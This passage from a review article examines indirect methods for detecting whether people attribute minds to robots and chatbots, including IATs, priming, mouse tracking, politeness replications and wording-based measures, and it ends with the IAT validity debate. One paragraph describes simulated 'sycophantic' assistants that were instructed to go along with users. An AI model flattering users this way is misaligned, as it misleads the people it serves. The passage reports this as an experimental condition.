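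The order of the blocks may also have affected the scores. All pupils did the easier pairing first, and having to unlearn it would make most people slower in block 5 whatever they thought of robots. Pupils who are bad at switching between rules would slow down more, so they could look like pupils who see robots as mere machines. Researchers usually avoid this by having half the participants start with the other pairing.

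Erel, Shem Tov and colleagues (2019), in *Robots are Always Social*, did vary the order, and their robot, a small ball that rolls over a dome, looks nothing like a person. In the study, 24 students watched videos of the ball and pressed keys to say whether it moved to the front or the back. They used the same keys to sort words about being willing or unwilling to interact. Earlier research had found that people see the forward movement as friendly and the backward one as unfriendly. The students were slower at both tasks when "front" shared a key with unwillingness, even though they could win $100 for doing well. Erel and colleagues conclude that people can't help interpreting a robot's movements as social signals.

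An advantage of this design is that the students only had to report a direction, so they had no reason to think about what the robot wanted. But the association may not depend on the robot. English speakers call a friendly person forthcoming and an unfriendly one withdrawn, and they might respond just as slowly to an arrow pointing forward as to a ball rolling forward. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that people connect forward movement with willingness, but not that they attribute willingness to the robot.

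### A robot behind the screen

People may see more of a mind in a robot that is in the room with them than in a picture of one. In *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception* (2024), Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues therefore placed a humanoid robot called Pepper and a human actor behind a large screen that could turn transparent. For six seconds, participants watched one of them perform an action, such as waving, blowing a kiss, jogging or drinking. The screen then turned opaque and showed two answers, such as "High Experience" and "Low Experience", and participants clicked the level they thought the action required. In other blocks, they judged agency in the same way.

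The robot and the human appeared in separate blocks, so participants never had to sort one against the other. Among 55 people aged 18 to 35, the robot received fewer "High Experience" answers than the human, and participants took longer to judge it. Surprisingly, the robot received more "High Agency" answers. Pekçetin and colleagues suggest that participants had expected little of the robot, and quote one who said, "The robot can do everything a human can do!"

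When Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) analysed all 160 participants in *Mind Perception at Play*, aged 18 to 73, the robot no longer led in agency. It still received fewer "High Experience" answers than the human, and participants now took longer to answer about it in the agency blocks too. The statistical test counts only whether each person was slower for the robot or the human. Its result implies that, for each dimension, 101 people were slower for the robot and 59, more than a third, were slower for the human.

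Despite its name, the task has little in common with an IAT. Participants were taught what agency and experience mean, then had up to 30 seconds to answer a question about them. Their answer is a direct measure, and only their response time and the path of the mouse are indirect. Pekçetin and colleagues acknowledge that there may be concerns about how implicit the task is, because each action lasts six seconds. It is also hard to know why someone was slow. A participant might have been unsure whether Pepper could feel, or might have wondered what capacity a robot needs to pretend to drink.

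Part of that uncertainty comes from the words themselves. *Studying mind perception in social robotics implicitly* describes a norming study by the same group, which checks that people understand test materials as intended. In it, 274 people rated 40 mental capacities by category (agency or experience) and by level (high or low). An algorithm then grouped capacities that people rated alike. The ratings supported the division into agency and experience, but each contained smaller clusters, and people's comments showed that they understood some ideas as belonging to both.

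Checking the length and familiarity of words matters more for some tests than for others. A long or rare word slows people down in both halves of an IAT, so most of its effect cancels out when researchers subtract the response times in one half from those in the other. But if they compare responses to agency words with responses to experience words, a difference might come from word length or familiarity. Ambiguous words are a problem for both comparisons. If a participant isn't sure whether "alert" is about feeling, she may classify it differently each time she sees it, which adds noise to her score.

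Reaction times also varied with what robots did in Saltık's (2022) master's thesis, *Explicit and implicit measurement of mind perception in social robots*. In this study of 185 participants, reaction times for communicative actions differed from those for biological and neutral actions. But ratings for neutral actions differed from those for the other two types.

### Priming with robots

Researchers can avoid setting two categories against each other by priming people with one word or picture before they respond to another. In *Ascribing emotions to robots*, Spatola and Wudarczyk (2021) studied how people explicitly and implicitly attribute two kinds of emotion to robots. People also see primary emotions, such as fear and anger, in animals. Secondary emotions, such as guilt and regret, require more complex thought, and people tend to regard them as uniquely human.

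In one such task, 37 students in France saw the word "human" or "robot" for half a second. Half a second after it vanished, they saw another word, such as "guilt", "anger" or "morning", and pressed a key to say whether it named an emotion. They also had to remember the first word until the end of the trial. They took longer to recognise secondary emotions after "robot" than after "human", but the difference for primary emotions was not significant.

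On average, the students associated complex feelings less with robots than with humans, which matches what people say when asked. If unspoken attributions exist, they would have to show up in individuals whose delay is unusually small. Even then, a simpler explanation would be that people read and hear about guilt mostly in connection with other people, so "human" may bring the word to mind faster whatever they believe about robots. The second word also appeared a full second after the first, which gave the students time to think about the first one deliberately.

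In *Model of dual anthropomorphism*, Złotowski, Sumioka and colleagues gave people much less time to respond. First, 40 students in Japan played the host of a quiz show, with a robot called Robovie R2 as the contestant. For half of them, the robot raised its arms and exclaimed "Yippee" when it answered correctly, and lowered its head when it answered incorrectly. For the others, it reacted unemotionally. The students then moved to a computer, where a picture of Robovie or of an unfamiliar robot appeared for 100 ms, followed by a silhouette that they had half a second to classify as a human or an object.

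If the emotional robot had come to seem more human, its picture should have made human silhouettes easier to recognise. Złotowski and colleagues found no significant effect for any combination of robot and silhouette, although students who had met the emotional robot did attribute more human traits to it in a questionnaire. (*Implicit measures of anthropomorphism* describes the experiment as having found the predicted priming effect, but the original analysis does not support that.)

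The experiment also shows the difference between reliability and construct validity. The students' accuracy scores had very high internal consistency, at 0.98 for human silhouettes and 0.97 for objects. But this means only that some students were consistently better than others at recognising silhouettes, which probably depends on eyesight and motor speed. It doesn't show that the task measured anything about robots. Accuracy for human silhouettes after a picture of Robovie correlated weakly and negatively with the other measures of anthropomorphism, and Złotowski and colleagues question whether the task measured anthropomorphism at all.

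Priming can also test whether people read emotions into nonhuman faces. For *Implicit measures of anthropomorphism*, Mike Dacey and Jennifer Coane showed people pictures of animals that looked happy or sad, then asked them to classify words as positive or negative. The apparent emotions were often misleading. For example, a monkey that bares its teeth seems to be smiling but is more likely to be afraid or submissive. Participants made more mistakes when the word didn't match the animal's apparent mood, and this effect seemed stronger in older adults. Response times showed no consistent effect.

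Dacey and Coane also ran the task with human faces and found the same pattern as with primate faces, which suggests that people read the two in a similar way. Few studies of robots include such a comparison. However, the effect emerged when people had more time to process the picture, so it is less certain that the effect was automatic. People can also read an emotion in a face without believing that anyone feels it. A photograph of an actor pretending to cry would probably affect their responses to the words too.

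Some indirect tests measure whether people like a robot rather than whether they think it has a mind. In *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, Yamaguchi used priming and a version of the IAT with a single target category to study emotional reactions to robot faces. Someone can find a robot's face unpleasant without thinking there is a mind behind it.

### Turning robots upside down

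People recognise human bodies and faces partly by how the parts are arranged, so they find them harder to recognise upside down. They recognise objects such as houses more by their individual parts, so inverting the picture makes less difference. Sacino, Cocchella and colleagues (2022), in *Human- or object-like?*, used this inversion effect to test whether people process pictures of robots as they do pictures of humans.

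In each trial, participants saw a picture for 250 ms, either upright or upside down. After a one-second blank screen, they saw the picture again next to its mirror image and had to choose the original. Sacino and colleagues measured accuracy rather than speed, and ran three experiments with 302 participants in total. Robots' bodies were harder to recognise upside down, however humanlike the robots looked. For faces, the effect appeared only with highly humanlike robots.

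Sacino and colleagues tested whether asymmetry in the pictures, a problem in earlier research, could explain their results. A figure with one arm raised is easy to tell from its mirror image, so lopsided pictures can produce different results from symmetrical ones. The researchers calculated how asymmetrical each body was and found no difference between categories. An earlier experiment by Złotowski and Bartneck had reported an inversion effect for robots without systematically checking for asymmetry.

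Participants in the first experiment barely attributed mental abilities to the robots when asked, with an average of 1.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. The task measures how people process shapes, so their results don't show that they held a belief they denied. Someone can see that a coat on a hook looks like a man without supposing that it has thoughts. Sacino and colleagues call what they measured "cognitive anthropomorphism" and distinguish it from attributing human qualities, though it may contribute to a first impression of a mind. The task is also of little use for studying chatbots, because it relies on turning images of bodies upside down and a chatbot has no body.

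### Following the mouse

A slow answer indicates that someone hesitated, but it doesn't show what else she was considering. Mouse tracking can provide a clue. The two possible answers appear in the upper corners of the screen, and software records the path of the cursor. Researchers measure the path's greatest distance from a straight line and the area between the two. If the cursor bends towards the other answer before reaching the chosen one, they infer that the other answer also attracted the participant.

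This would help with people who give ChatGPT the lowest possible rating for consciousness, the group questionnaires reveal least about. Suppose two of them had to click "yes" or "no" to whether ChatGPT can feel pain. One might move the cursor straight to "no", while the other drifted towards "yes" before clicking "no". Unlike a D score, this result would be about ChatGPT alone, and it would distinguish between two people who gave the same answer.

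The evidence so far is thin. When Pekçetin and colleagues tracked mouse movements in their experiment with Pepper, the 55 younger participants took more curved paths when judging the robot's experience than when judging the human's. In the full sample of 160, this difference was no longer significant (p = 0.08 for the path's greatest distance from a straight line and 0.06 for the area between the two). The wider range of ages may have obscured a real effect, or the first result may have been a fluke.

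Two conference abstracts describe further experiments but report no results. In *Wall-E versus Terminator*, Giebeler and Wiese planned to have 104 participants choose which of two robots better fits a word such as "reason" or "love". This makes the judgement relative again, since a participant has to pick a robot for "love" even if she thinks neither can feel it. *In the Face of Uncertainty*, by Giebeler, avoids this by having people judge 20 robots on their capacities to act, plan, feel and sense. Giebeler expects more uncertainty about experience than about agency.

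Giebeler also suggests that people may be reluctant to say that robots feel because saying so seems to violate a social norm. If so, a mouse path that bends towards "yes" before ending at "no" could come from a user who knows she believes the chatbot has feelings but decides at the last moment not to admit it. It could also come from someone who isn't sure what "feel" means. Mouse tracking can show that two answers competed, but a researcher would need other evidence to establish that the rejected answer was a belief, let alone an unconscious one.

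### From robots to chatbots

There appears to be no published response-time test of whether people attribute a mind to a chatbot. Researchers have used an IAT to study AI in general, but it measured only whether people view AI positively. Work on mind attribution has been limited to robots, mostly shown in pictures or videos. Even Roselli and colleagues (2026) used silhouettes. Participants watched Pepper in person, and the Japanese students played a quiz with a real robot, but they saw only pictures during the priming task.

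Results for robots may not carry over to chatbots. A robot can seem human because of its silhouette or a wave of its hand, whereas a chatbot seems human mainly through its language. Many people have also talked to a chatbot for hours but seen robots only in films, so their associations with the word "robot" may come more from fiction than from any machine they have used.

Researchers could easily put chatbots into an IAT, but the scores would be harder to interpret. They would need to replace the silhouettes, most obviously with product names. Claude, one of the best-known chatbots, has a man's name, so participants might associate it with humans for reasons unrelated to its mind. Whole messages would be more realistic, but people take several seconds to read them, and differences in reading speed could hide a difference of 150 ms.

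The result would also depend on which category chatbots are compared with. A user might sort feeling words more easily with people than with chatbots, but more easily with chatbots than with search engines. She would then seem to believe that chatbots lack feelings in one test and that they have them in the other, even though her beliefs had not changed. The mental words would also need to be normed again, because users already see some of them, such as "memory" and "thinking", in chatbot interfaces.

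## Can users' behaviour and wording reveal what they think of an AI's mind?

Researchers can watch how people treat a machine while they use it, or study what they write to it and about it. Unlike response-time tests, in which people sort words and silhouettes away from the chatbot, these methods draw on actual use, and they can capture reactions that people don't notice or soon forget. But people say "please" to a machine for many reasons, so researchers have to rule out other explanations before inferring that someone believes it has a mind.

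### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested whether people apply social rules to computers. They took findings about how people treat each other, replaced one of the people with a computer, and looked for the same result. This approach became known as "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people follow social rules with computers "mindlessly", meaning without reflection.

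The best-known experiment tested whether ordinary manners also affect people's answers when a computer asks about its own performance. A student usually judges a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks for an opinion than when someone else does. According to *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, 1999), people's answers also vary less when the person asking is the one being judged.

Participants first took a lesson on a computer, which showed them 20 facts about American culture. After each fact, they rated how much they already knew about it. They believed the computer was choosing facts to suit them, but everyone saw the same 20. The computer then gave them a 12-question multiple-choice test, told them they had each got eight right, and praised its own teaching. Finally, they rated the lesson and the scoring on a list of adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Some gave these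 ratings on the computer that had taught them, and others on an identical computer in another room.

The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Even so, participants who answered on the computer that had taught them gave an average rating of 5.6, while those who answered on a different computer gave 4.5. The first group's answers also varied less, as would be expected if people were telling white lies. The participants were experienced computer users and insisted they had not been polite to a machine.

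If the effect was real, participants were unaware of what had influenced their ratings, but they need not have held an unconscious belief. A direct question from whoever has just taught them may prompt people to be polite out of habit, without any thought about feelings. Nass and Moon themselves rejected anthropomorphism, by which they meant a deliberate belief that computers have human characteristics, as an explanation. Another experiment in their review supports them: people thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one, a mistake they could make without thinking the television had a mind.

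### The replication

In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, mostly young adults, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. (CASA stands for "computers are social actors".) The experiment followed the original scripts, down to the wording of the computer's praise for itself. This time the average rating was 5.7 in both groups, and the answers varied about equally.

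The original study had only ten people in each group, and the difference between the groups was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a social psychology experiment. Heyselaar's figures make a difference of more than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely. This result also counts against the usual explanation of the effect. Nass and Byron Reeves had argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, so people respond automatically to social cues from a computer, however experienced they are. If they were right, the effect should still appear after thirty years of practice with computers.

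Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. In the early 1990s, few people had a computer at home, and those who used one mostly typed documents and emails, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was a novelty. Other experiments seem to fit this pattern. Researchers found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But it is debatable whether a text chatbot was familiar technology in 2003. Without a separate measure of novelty, researchers can call a technology new whenever people respond to it socially and old whenever they don't.

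The original result may also have been a fluke, since large differences between small groups can easily arise by chance. Heyselaar suggests a third possibility, that participants in 2022 assumed the two computers shared data and were therefore polite on both. The averages are consistent with this, because both groups in the replication gave ratings close to those of the polite group in the original. But the two experiments took place decades apart and on different continents, so a direct comparison of their averages proves little.

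The replication doesn't show how people respond to chatbots, because chatbots say "I" and can express sympathy, both of which Nass and his colleagues deliberately left out. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will respond socially to language models, because the models are still new and give stronger social cues than desktop computers. If the response depends on novelty, it should weaken as people get used to chatbots. Researchers could test this by following new users for a year.

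### When people think the computer is a person

Most early experiments compared one computer with another. For example, *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) found that people did more to help a computer that had helped them than they did to help a different computer. This shows that people return favours to computers, but not that they treat a computer as they would treat a person. To test that, some participants would have to deal with a person, or believe they were.

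In *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), Shechtman and Horowitz had 130 students imagine that their plane had crashed in the desert and rank 12 items, such as a torch and a mirror, by how useful they would be for survival. The students then discussed their rankings by text. Half believed they were writing to a computer program, and half to another student in the next room. All the replies were scripted, in an assertive version and a deferential one. Each student received one version, and both versions were used in both groups.

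Students who thought they were writing to a person spent more time on their comments and wrote longer ones than students who thought they were writing to a computer (an average of 35 words, compared with 28). They also made over four times as many remarks about the relationship rather than the task, such as compliments, personal disclosures and hostile comments (an average of 11.9, compared with 2.8). Two coders who didn't know what each student believed guessed it correctly from the transcript 79% of the time. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) similarly found that people made more social displays towards a computerised interviewer when the researchers introduced it as human.

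Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment gives researchers a good reason to take wording seriously, because the students' beliefs about their partner were the only planned difference between the two groups and affected what they wrote. But the students knew what they believed and could have said so in a questionnaire. Their behaviour also matched their beliefs, as those who thought they were writing to a program were much less sociable. They still made an average of 2.8 sociable remarks, which could reflect an unspoken sense that someone was there or simply how people write in a discussion. The coders' examples of such remarks included "What do you think?", which many people now ask chatbots.

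### Leaving a choice for a robot

Considerate behaviour might reveal more than polite wording, because it can mean giving something up. In the social mindfulness task, a participant takes one of three objects, such as two blue pens and a black one, and someone else then picks from the remaining two. Taking the black pen leaves the other person only blue ones, while taking a blue pen leaves them a choice of colour. Researchers count how often the participant leaves a choice.

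In *One size fits all?*, Nientimp, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether this task works with robots. In their first study, 32 people took home Cozmo, a small robot that can speak, recognise faces and display emotions, and spent at least 20 minutes with it on each of three days. On the first day, participants were no more likely to leave a choice when Cozmo would pick next than when nobody would. The same was true on the third day, although by then they rated Cozmo as more humanlike. If anything, those who saw it as most humanlike left it a choice less often, but this was not quite significant (p = 0.053).

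Someone convinced that Cozmo has a mind could still doubt that it wants a pen, so these results don't necessarily show that people think a robot has no preferences. Nientimp and colleagues therefore had 180 people rate how useful various objects would be to a human and to a robot. The objects in the original task averaged 5.8 out of 10 for humans and 1.3 for robots. For the second study, the researchers used objects with similar scores for both, such as a router and a USB key.

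In the second study, 200 people did the task online with an imaginary human and an imaginary robot. Half read descriptions that emphasised each partner's emotions and intentions, and the others read neutral ones. To allow for people's favourite colours, the researchers compared their choices with those in trials that had two objects of each colour, where any choice left both colours available. By this measure, people were considerate to the robot too. Describing the human's emotions and intentions raised considerate behaviour from 2.6% to 11.3%, but describing the robot's made almost no difference (6.8% and 7.0%).

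If people were considerate to the robot because they saw a mind in it, the description of its emotions should have had more effect. They may have left it a choice because they generally do so for whoever comes next, or because the objects mattered little to them. Nientimp and colleagues acknowledge that a USB key is easier to give up than a nice watch. The statistics are not conclusive, since the pattern for the robot did not differ significantly from the pattern for the human (p = 0.17). Still, the two studies show that a test designed for people can easily give misleading results with machines. People in the first study may have seen a mind in the machine even though they showed it little consideration, while those in the second may have been considerate for other reasons.

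### "She comforted me" or "it comforted me"

Researchers can also examine how people describe an AI system to someone else. AnthroScore, which Myra Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, automatically measures how far a text presents something as human. It uses a masked language model, which predicts a missing word from the words around it.

Suppose a user writes, "The chatbot comforted me after the interview." The software hides "the chatbot" and calculates how likely the model would be to fill the gap with a human pronoun, such as "he" or "she", and how likely with a non-human one, such as "it". The score is

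log (probability of a human pronoun / probability of a non-human pronoun).

If the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.15, a human pronoun is four times as likely, and the score is log 4, or about 1.4. Zero means both kinds of pronoun are equally likely, and a negative score means a non-human pronoun is more likely. "The chatbot crashed twice" would probably score lower than the sentence about comfort. The user doesn't have to use a human pronoun herself, and she may not know that her choice of verb affects the score.

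In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,101 people to talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to behave in humanlike ways often, for example by expressing empathy or referring to its own feelings, and the other to do so rarely. Afterwards, participants filled in a questionnaire, the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale, and described the chatbot in a short paragraph, which the researchers scored with AnthroScore.

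Both measures were higher for the more humanlike version. Its average questionnaire rating was 4 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for the other version. In the typical description of it, a human pronoun was four times as likely as a non-human one, compared with three times for the other version. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's behaviour affects both what people say about it when asked and how they implicitly see it.

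The descriptions provide much weaker evidence than the questionnaire. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who had talked to the more humanlike chatbot would have the higher questionnaire score about 71% of the time. If all 1,101 descriptions were analysed, the published statistic implies that this participant would have the higher AnthroScore only about 52% of the time, when chance would be 50%. On the same assumption, the p-value would be around 0.17, but the paper reports one below 0.05. The difference could be real, but it is too small for us to infer much about any individual.

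A high AnthroScore may also reflect what the chatbot did. If it talked about its childhood, a participant who writes "the chatbot told me about growing up" is reporting accurately, even if they found the story absurd. That sentence would probably score high because "she told me about growing up" sounds natural. "The chatbot doesn't love anyone" might score high for the same reason, although it denies that the chatbot has a feeling. Even the less humanlike chatbot's typical description suited a human pronoun better than a nonhuman one, so a score above zero can't by itself show that the writer believes the chatbot has a mind. Verbs like "told", "helped" and "suggested" may be enough to produce such a score.

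Automatic scores can also disagree with people's impressions. In a pilot study for *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, researchers built three chatbots and compared an automatic measure of how anthropomorphic the chatbots' messages were with users' perceptions, and the two did not match well. The study scored the chatbots' wording rather than the users', but its result is a reason not to treat a language model's reading of a text as a substitute for what a person thinks.

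### Who attributes a mind to whom?

A description written afterwards can't show when in a conversation a user began to treat the chatbot as having a mind. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, developed a measure that labels every message in a conversation. They point out that earlier measures of wording don't record whose mind the words are about. "I feel awful" and "Do you feel awful?" both contain a word for a mental state, but only the second attributes one to the chatbot. Their measure therefore distinguishes four directions:

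| Direction | Example | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| User to self | "I'm feeling optimistic!" | About 96% of the user's |
| User to assistant | "What do you think?" | 34% of the user's |
| Assistant to self | "I think that's smart" | 32% of the assistant's |
| Assistant to user | "It sounds like you have a great plan already" | 75% of the assistant's |

The rules for the second direction are fairly strict. Thanking the assistant, asking "How are you?" and requesting information with "Can you tell me...?" don't count. Asking whether it understands someone counts, as does asking for its opinion or preferences. So does presenting a disclosure as something for the assistant to hear, as in "I haven't told anyone this".

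Two trained coders applied the rules to the same 30 messages. Their agreement on attributions from user to assistant was very good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). But the sample was small, and only six or seven of the messages contained such an attribution. A language model then labelled a larger sample, and Yan and colleagues trained a smaller model on those labels to process the rest. The smaller model found four of the six attributions that both coders had agreed on.

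The coders' agreement shows that people can apply the rules consistently, but it does not show that the messages reveal beliefs. The rules classify a message by what it is about, whether or not the writer thinks it is true, so they also count negated statements. A message such as "I know you can't feel anything" could be counted as a mind attribution even though the user explicitly denies that the AI can feel.

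Language models wrote the messages on both sides, with no human users. The models playing users were told to act as ordinary people, sometimes with an extra characteristic such as anxiety about relationships. The 34% therefore reflects how language models write when they play people. It also depended heavily on which model played the user, ranging from 18% with GPT-6-luna to 53% with OSim-8B, a model trained to imitate human behaviour. It can't be used as an estimate of how many real users' messages attribute a mind to a chatbot, let alone how many users believe a chatbot has one.

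Much of the figure also comes from requests for an opinion. When Yan and colleagues excluded messages with phrases such as "What do you think?", the share fell from 38% to 21%. (The starting figure is above 34% because every message counts equally here, which gives long conversations more weight.) This method is crude because it discards messages that also attribute a mind in some other way, and it misses unusual ways of asking for an opinion. A more selective method, which removed only opinion requests with no other sign of attribution, reduced the share from 34% to 26% in a smaller sample.

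Excluding requests for an opinion also shrank the differences between some types of user. The share of messages attributing a mind to the assistant was 13.4 percentage points higher for simulated users with anxiety about relationships than for the standard simulated user, the largest increase for any characteristic. Without those requests, the increase was 6.5 points, and the increase for extraverted users fell from 12.1 to 6.0. These users seemed more inclined to see a mind partly because they asked for opinions more often, which an instruction to be "outgoing and talkative" would encourage anyway.

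One of the checks shows especially clearly that wording may not reflect belief. When OSim-8B simulated users who had several people they could "really talk to", those users attributed a mind to the assistant more often than the standard user did, by about 10 points. If lonely people anthropomorphise more, the rate should have been lower. Yan and colleagues noticed that the model was repeating words from its instructions. When they excluded messages that did so, the increase almost disappeared.

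Simulated users may also respond differently from people. Some of the assistants had instructions to put the user's comfort first and go along with what she said. These sycophantic assistants attributed mental states to themselves much more often, but the simulated users attributed hardly any more to them. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, real people rated a chatbot as clearly more humanlike when it behaved that way. The two experiments differ in several respects, including what they measured, but Yan and colleagues warn that simulations may underestimate the assistant's influence, and they present their results as hypotheses to test with people.

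### Habit, politeness and convenience

Suppose researchers applied the same rules to real chat logs and found that a user often asks the chatbot what it thinks. She may believe it has opinions, but she may also be following a habit, being polite, or using the quickest way to get what she wants.

Habit is a plausible explanation because people have asked each other "What do you think?" all their lives. They may also acquire new habits from machines. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a proposal that, with experience, people stop applying the social scripts they use with other people to media and develop separate ones. A user might then end every request to a chatbot with "thanks" because that is how she has always written to chatbots. Researchers could test for habit by checking whether she writes the same way to a search engine or an automated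 helpline.

A user may also be polite because she thinks rudeness is a bad habit, or that someone at the company will read her messages. In the original politeness experiment, participants may have been sparing the feelings of the people who made the program, although those who answered on the other computer would have had the same reason to be kind. Yan and colleagues don't count thanks, which excludes some of the most obvious courtesies. But a polite user may write "I hope you don't mind another question", which mentions a mental state but is often just a formula. If users are polite because they think someone may read the conversation, they should write more bluntly when they are sure nobody will.

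Convenience may be the main reason users talk to chatbots as if they had minds. "What do you think?" is short and reliably produces an assessment. A user who wanted to avoid any suggestion of a mind would have to write something like "List the strengths and weaknesses of the above text", which is longer and may get a worse answer if she forgets to mention something. Companies design chatbots to respond to everyday language, so a user who talks to one as if to a person is using it as intended. Even a user who asks "Do you understand what I mean?" may only be checking that her instructions were clear. Likewise, some of Yan and colleagues' simulated users asked how the assistant knew personal details that they had not mentioned. Under the measure, this counts as treating the assistant as something that knows, but a real user might ask the same question because she was worried about her privacy.

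Wording also depends on what the conversation is about. Yan and colleagues read 40 simulated conversations in which the user attributed a mind to the assistant in the second exchange. In 32 of them, these attributions later faded, most often because the user turned to the task at hand. If a real user stopped asking a chatbot for opinions once they started on her tax return, that would be poor evidence that she had stopped believing it had a mind.

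An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers might give users a button that assesses their text with one click. Users who had asked "What do you think?" for convenience should switch to the button. Someone who kept typing the question might do so from habit. If she explained that she wanted the chatbot's own opinion and not a standard assessment, that would be better evidence that she attributed a mind to it, but it would not show that the belief was unconscious, since she could report it.

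Behaviour that takes time or effort is harder to attribute to habit or convenience. Nientimp and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who saw a mind in a robot were willing to do dull tasks to protect it from harassment. But they might do this because they dislike seeing anything mistreated, and some would probably do the same to protect a statue.

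## What did the dispute over the Implicit Association Test establish?

Psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about whether an indirect test can reveal what people think without knowing it. Most of the argument has been about the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998, and most of the evidence comes from IATs about race, politics and self-esteem. In a race IAT, participants sort Black and white faces together with pleasant and unpleasant words, and researchers infer from their speed which faces they prefer. Supporters have claimed that such tests measure something lasting about a person, that the person is unaware of it, and that it both predicts and helps to cause their behaviour. Anyone who used an IAT to show that users unconsciously believe a chatbot has a mind, and that this belief puts them at risk, would have to make similar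 claims.

### Do people get the same score twice?

IAT scores are fairly consistent within one sitting, but much less so from one month to the next. *On the Death of Implicit Association Tests (IATs)*, a journal editorial, cites meta-analytic results from Greenwald and Lai (2020) in which internal consistency was 0.80 and scores from different occasions correlated at 0.50. Scores on IATs about politics are more stable, with a correlation of 0.70 between occasions.

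In *Temporal Stability of Implicit and Explicit Measures*, Gawronski, Morrison and colleagues (2017) tested people twice, one to two months apart, on race, politics and how they saw themselves. Scores from the two sessions correlated at 0.54 for the indirect measures and 0.75 for the matching questionnaires, although both types of measure had similar internal consistency. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of people who score in the top half on an indirect measure the first time do so again, compared with 77% for the questionnaires and 50% by chance.

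The philosopher Edouard Machery (2021) saw this instability as evidence against the test's construct validity. Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva, in *How Should We Think About Implicit Measures and Their Empirical "Anomalies"?*, replied that instability counts against the test only if researchers want to measure a lasting trait. An IAT may measure what is on someone's mind at that moment, which can change with their surroundings. Gawronski (2019) describes a study that supports this view. Gschwendner, Hofmann and Schmitt gave people the same IAT twice, two weeks apart, and the scores correlated at only 0.29. When they added background pictures that gave the items a context, the correlation rose to 0.72.

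Schimmack (2021) offers a less charitable explanation in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, concluding that the IAT measures a stable attitude, though not very accurately, and picks up very little that is specific to the occasion. More than 3,000 medical students took a race IAT three times over six years, and each time also rated how warmly they felt towards the groups. If their attitudes changed between occasions, a student's IAT score should match her ratings from the same occasion better than her ratings from another. The correlations were only slightly higher on the same occasion (0.19 to 0.20) than across occasions (0.17 to 0.19). The comparison isn't decisive, because something on a student's mind that day could affect how fast she sorts faces without changing her considered ratings.

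Both sides have to accept that a single IAT is weak evidence about one person. Averaging several sittings helps, and researchers have achieved a correlation of 0.89 over time this way. But by the usual formula, raising the correlation from 0.50 to 0.89 takes about eight sittings, and the editorial warns that repeated testing makes people more likely to drop out and better at faking.

How much the stability of scores would matter for chatbots depends on what researchers want to know. They would need stable scores to identify in January the users who are most likely to follow wrong advice in March. But if they wanted to know how a chatbot seems to someone who has just confided in it, they would want a score that can change. They would then have to test each person right after the conversation and keep the setting the same for everyone, perhaps by showing a chat window behind the test's words.

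### Can people predict their own scores?

Greenwald and Banaji once called the IAT "the clearest window now available into a region of the mind" that questions cannot reach. According to Schimmack, they now say only that it measures the strength of associations between concepts. The original claim rested largely on the weak correlation between IAT scores and what people say about themselves. But people may choose not to report a reaction they are aware of. Gawronski cites several studies in which indirect and direct measures agreed more closely among participants who were less motivated to control prejudiced reactions.

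Hahn, Judd and colleagues (2014) took a more direct approach, asking participants to predict their scores on IATs about five pairs of social groups before taking the tests. For each participant, they correlated the five predictions with the five scores. The median correlation was around 0.65, and accuracy was high whether the researchers described the IAT as a measure of "true beliefs" or of "cultural associations". The same people's questionnaire answers correlated only weakly with their scores, as usual. Participants apparently knew how they would react but didn't report that reaction as their opinion.

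Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn (2024), in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, combined 17 replications and found a corrected average correlation of 0.56. It was 0.61 in laboratory studies but 0.37 online. Hahn had run or closely supervised all 17, so independent replications would be useful. The method shows that people know which of their own reactions are stronger, but not whether they know how those reactions compare with other people's.

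Participants could also have predicted their scores without looking inward, by knowing which groups society looks down on. Goedderz and colleagues found evidence that participants' predictions drew on more than this knowledge. But participants might still have based their predictions on their ordinary opinions, assuming that their scores would match them.

In *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation*, Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris (2026) tried to rule out both shortcuts in eight experiments with 6,794 people. They gave participants information about unfamiliar targets, chosen to shift direct and indirect evaluations in opposite directions. Participants often predicted the wrong direction for the shift in their indirect scores. In an earlier version of the paper, *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, predictions and scores were related among people whose direct and indirect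 evaluations pointed the same way (a coefficient of 0.35), but hardly at all among those whose evaluations diverged (0.06).

These experiments are the best evidence so far that an indirect test can detect something people don't know about. They came out after Gawronski and Corneille's review, which found little strong evidence of unawareness, and they weaken the case that accurate prediction comes from introspection. But the researchers had created the participants' evaluations during the experiments, so the results may not apply to attitudes that people have had for years. Kurdi and colleagues present unconscious content as only one possible interpretation. People can also fail to predict how fast they will sort words without holding an unconscious belief.

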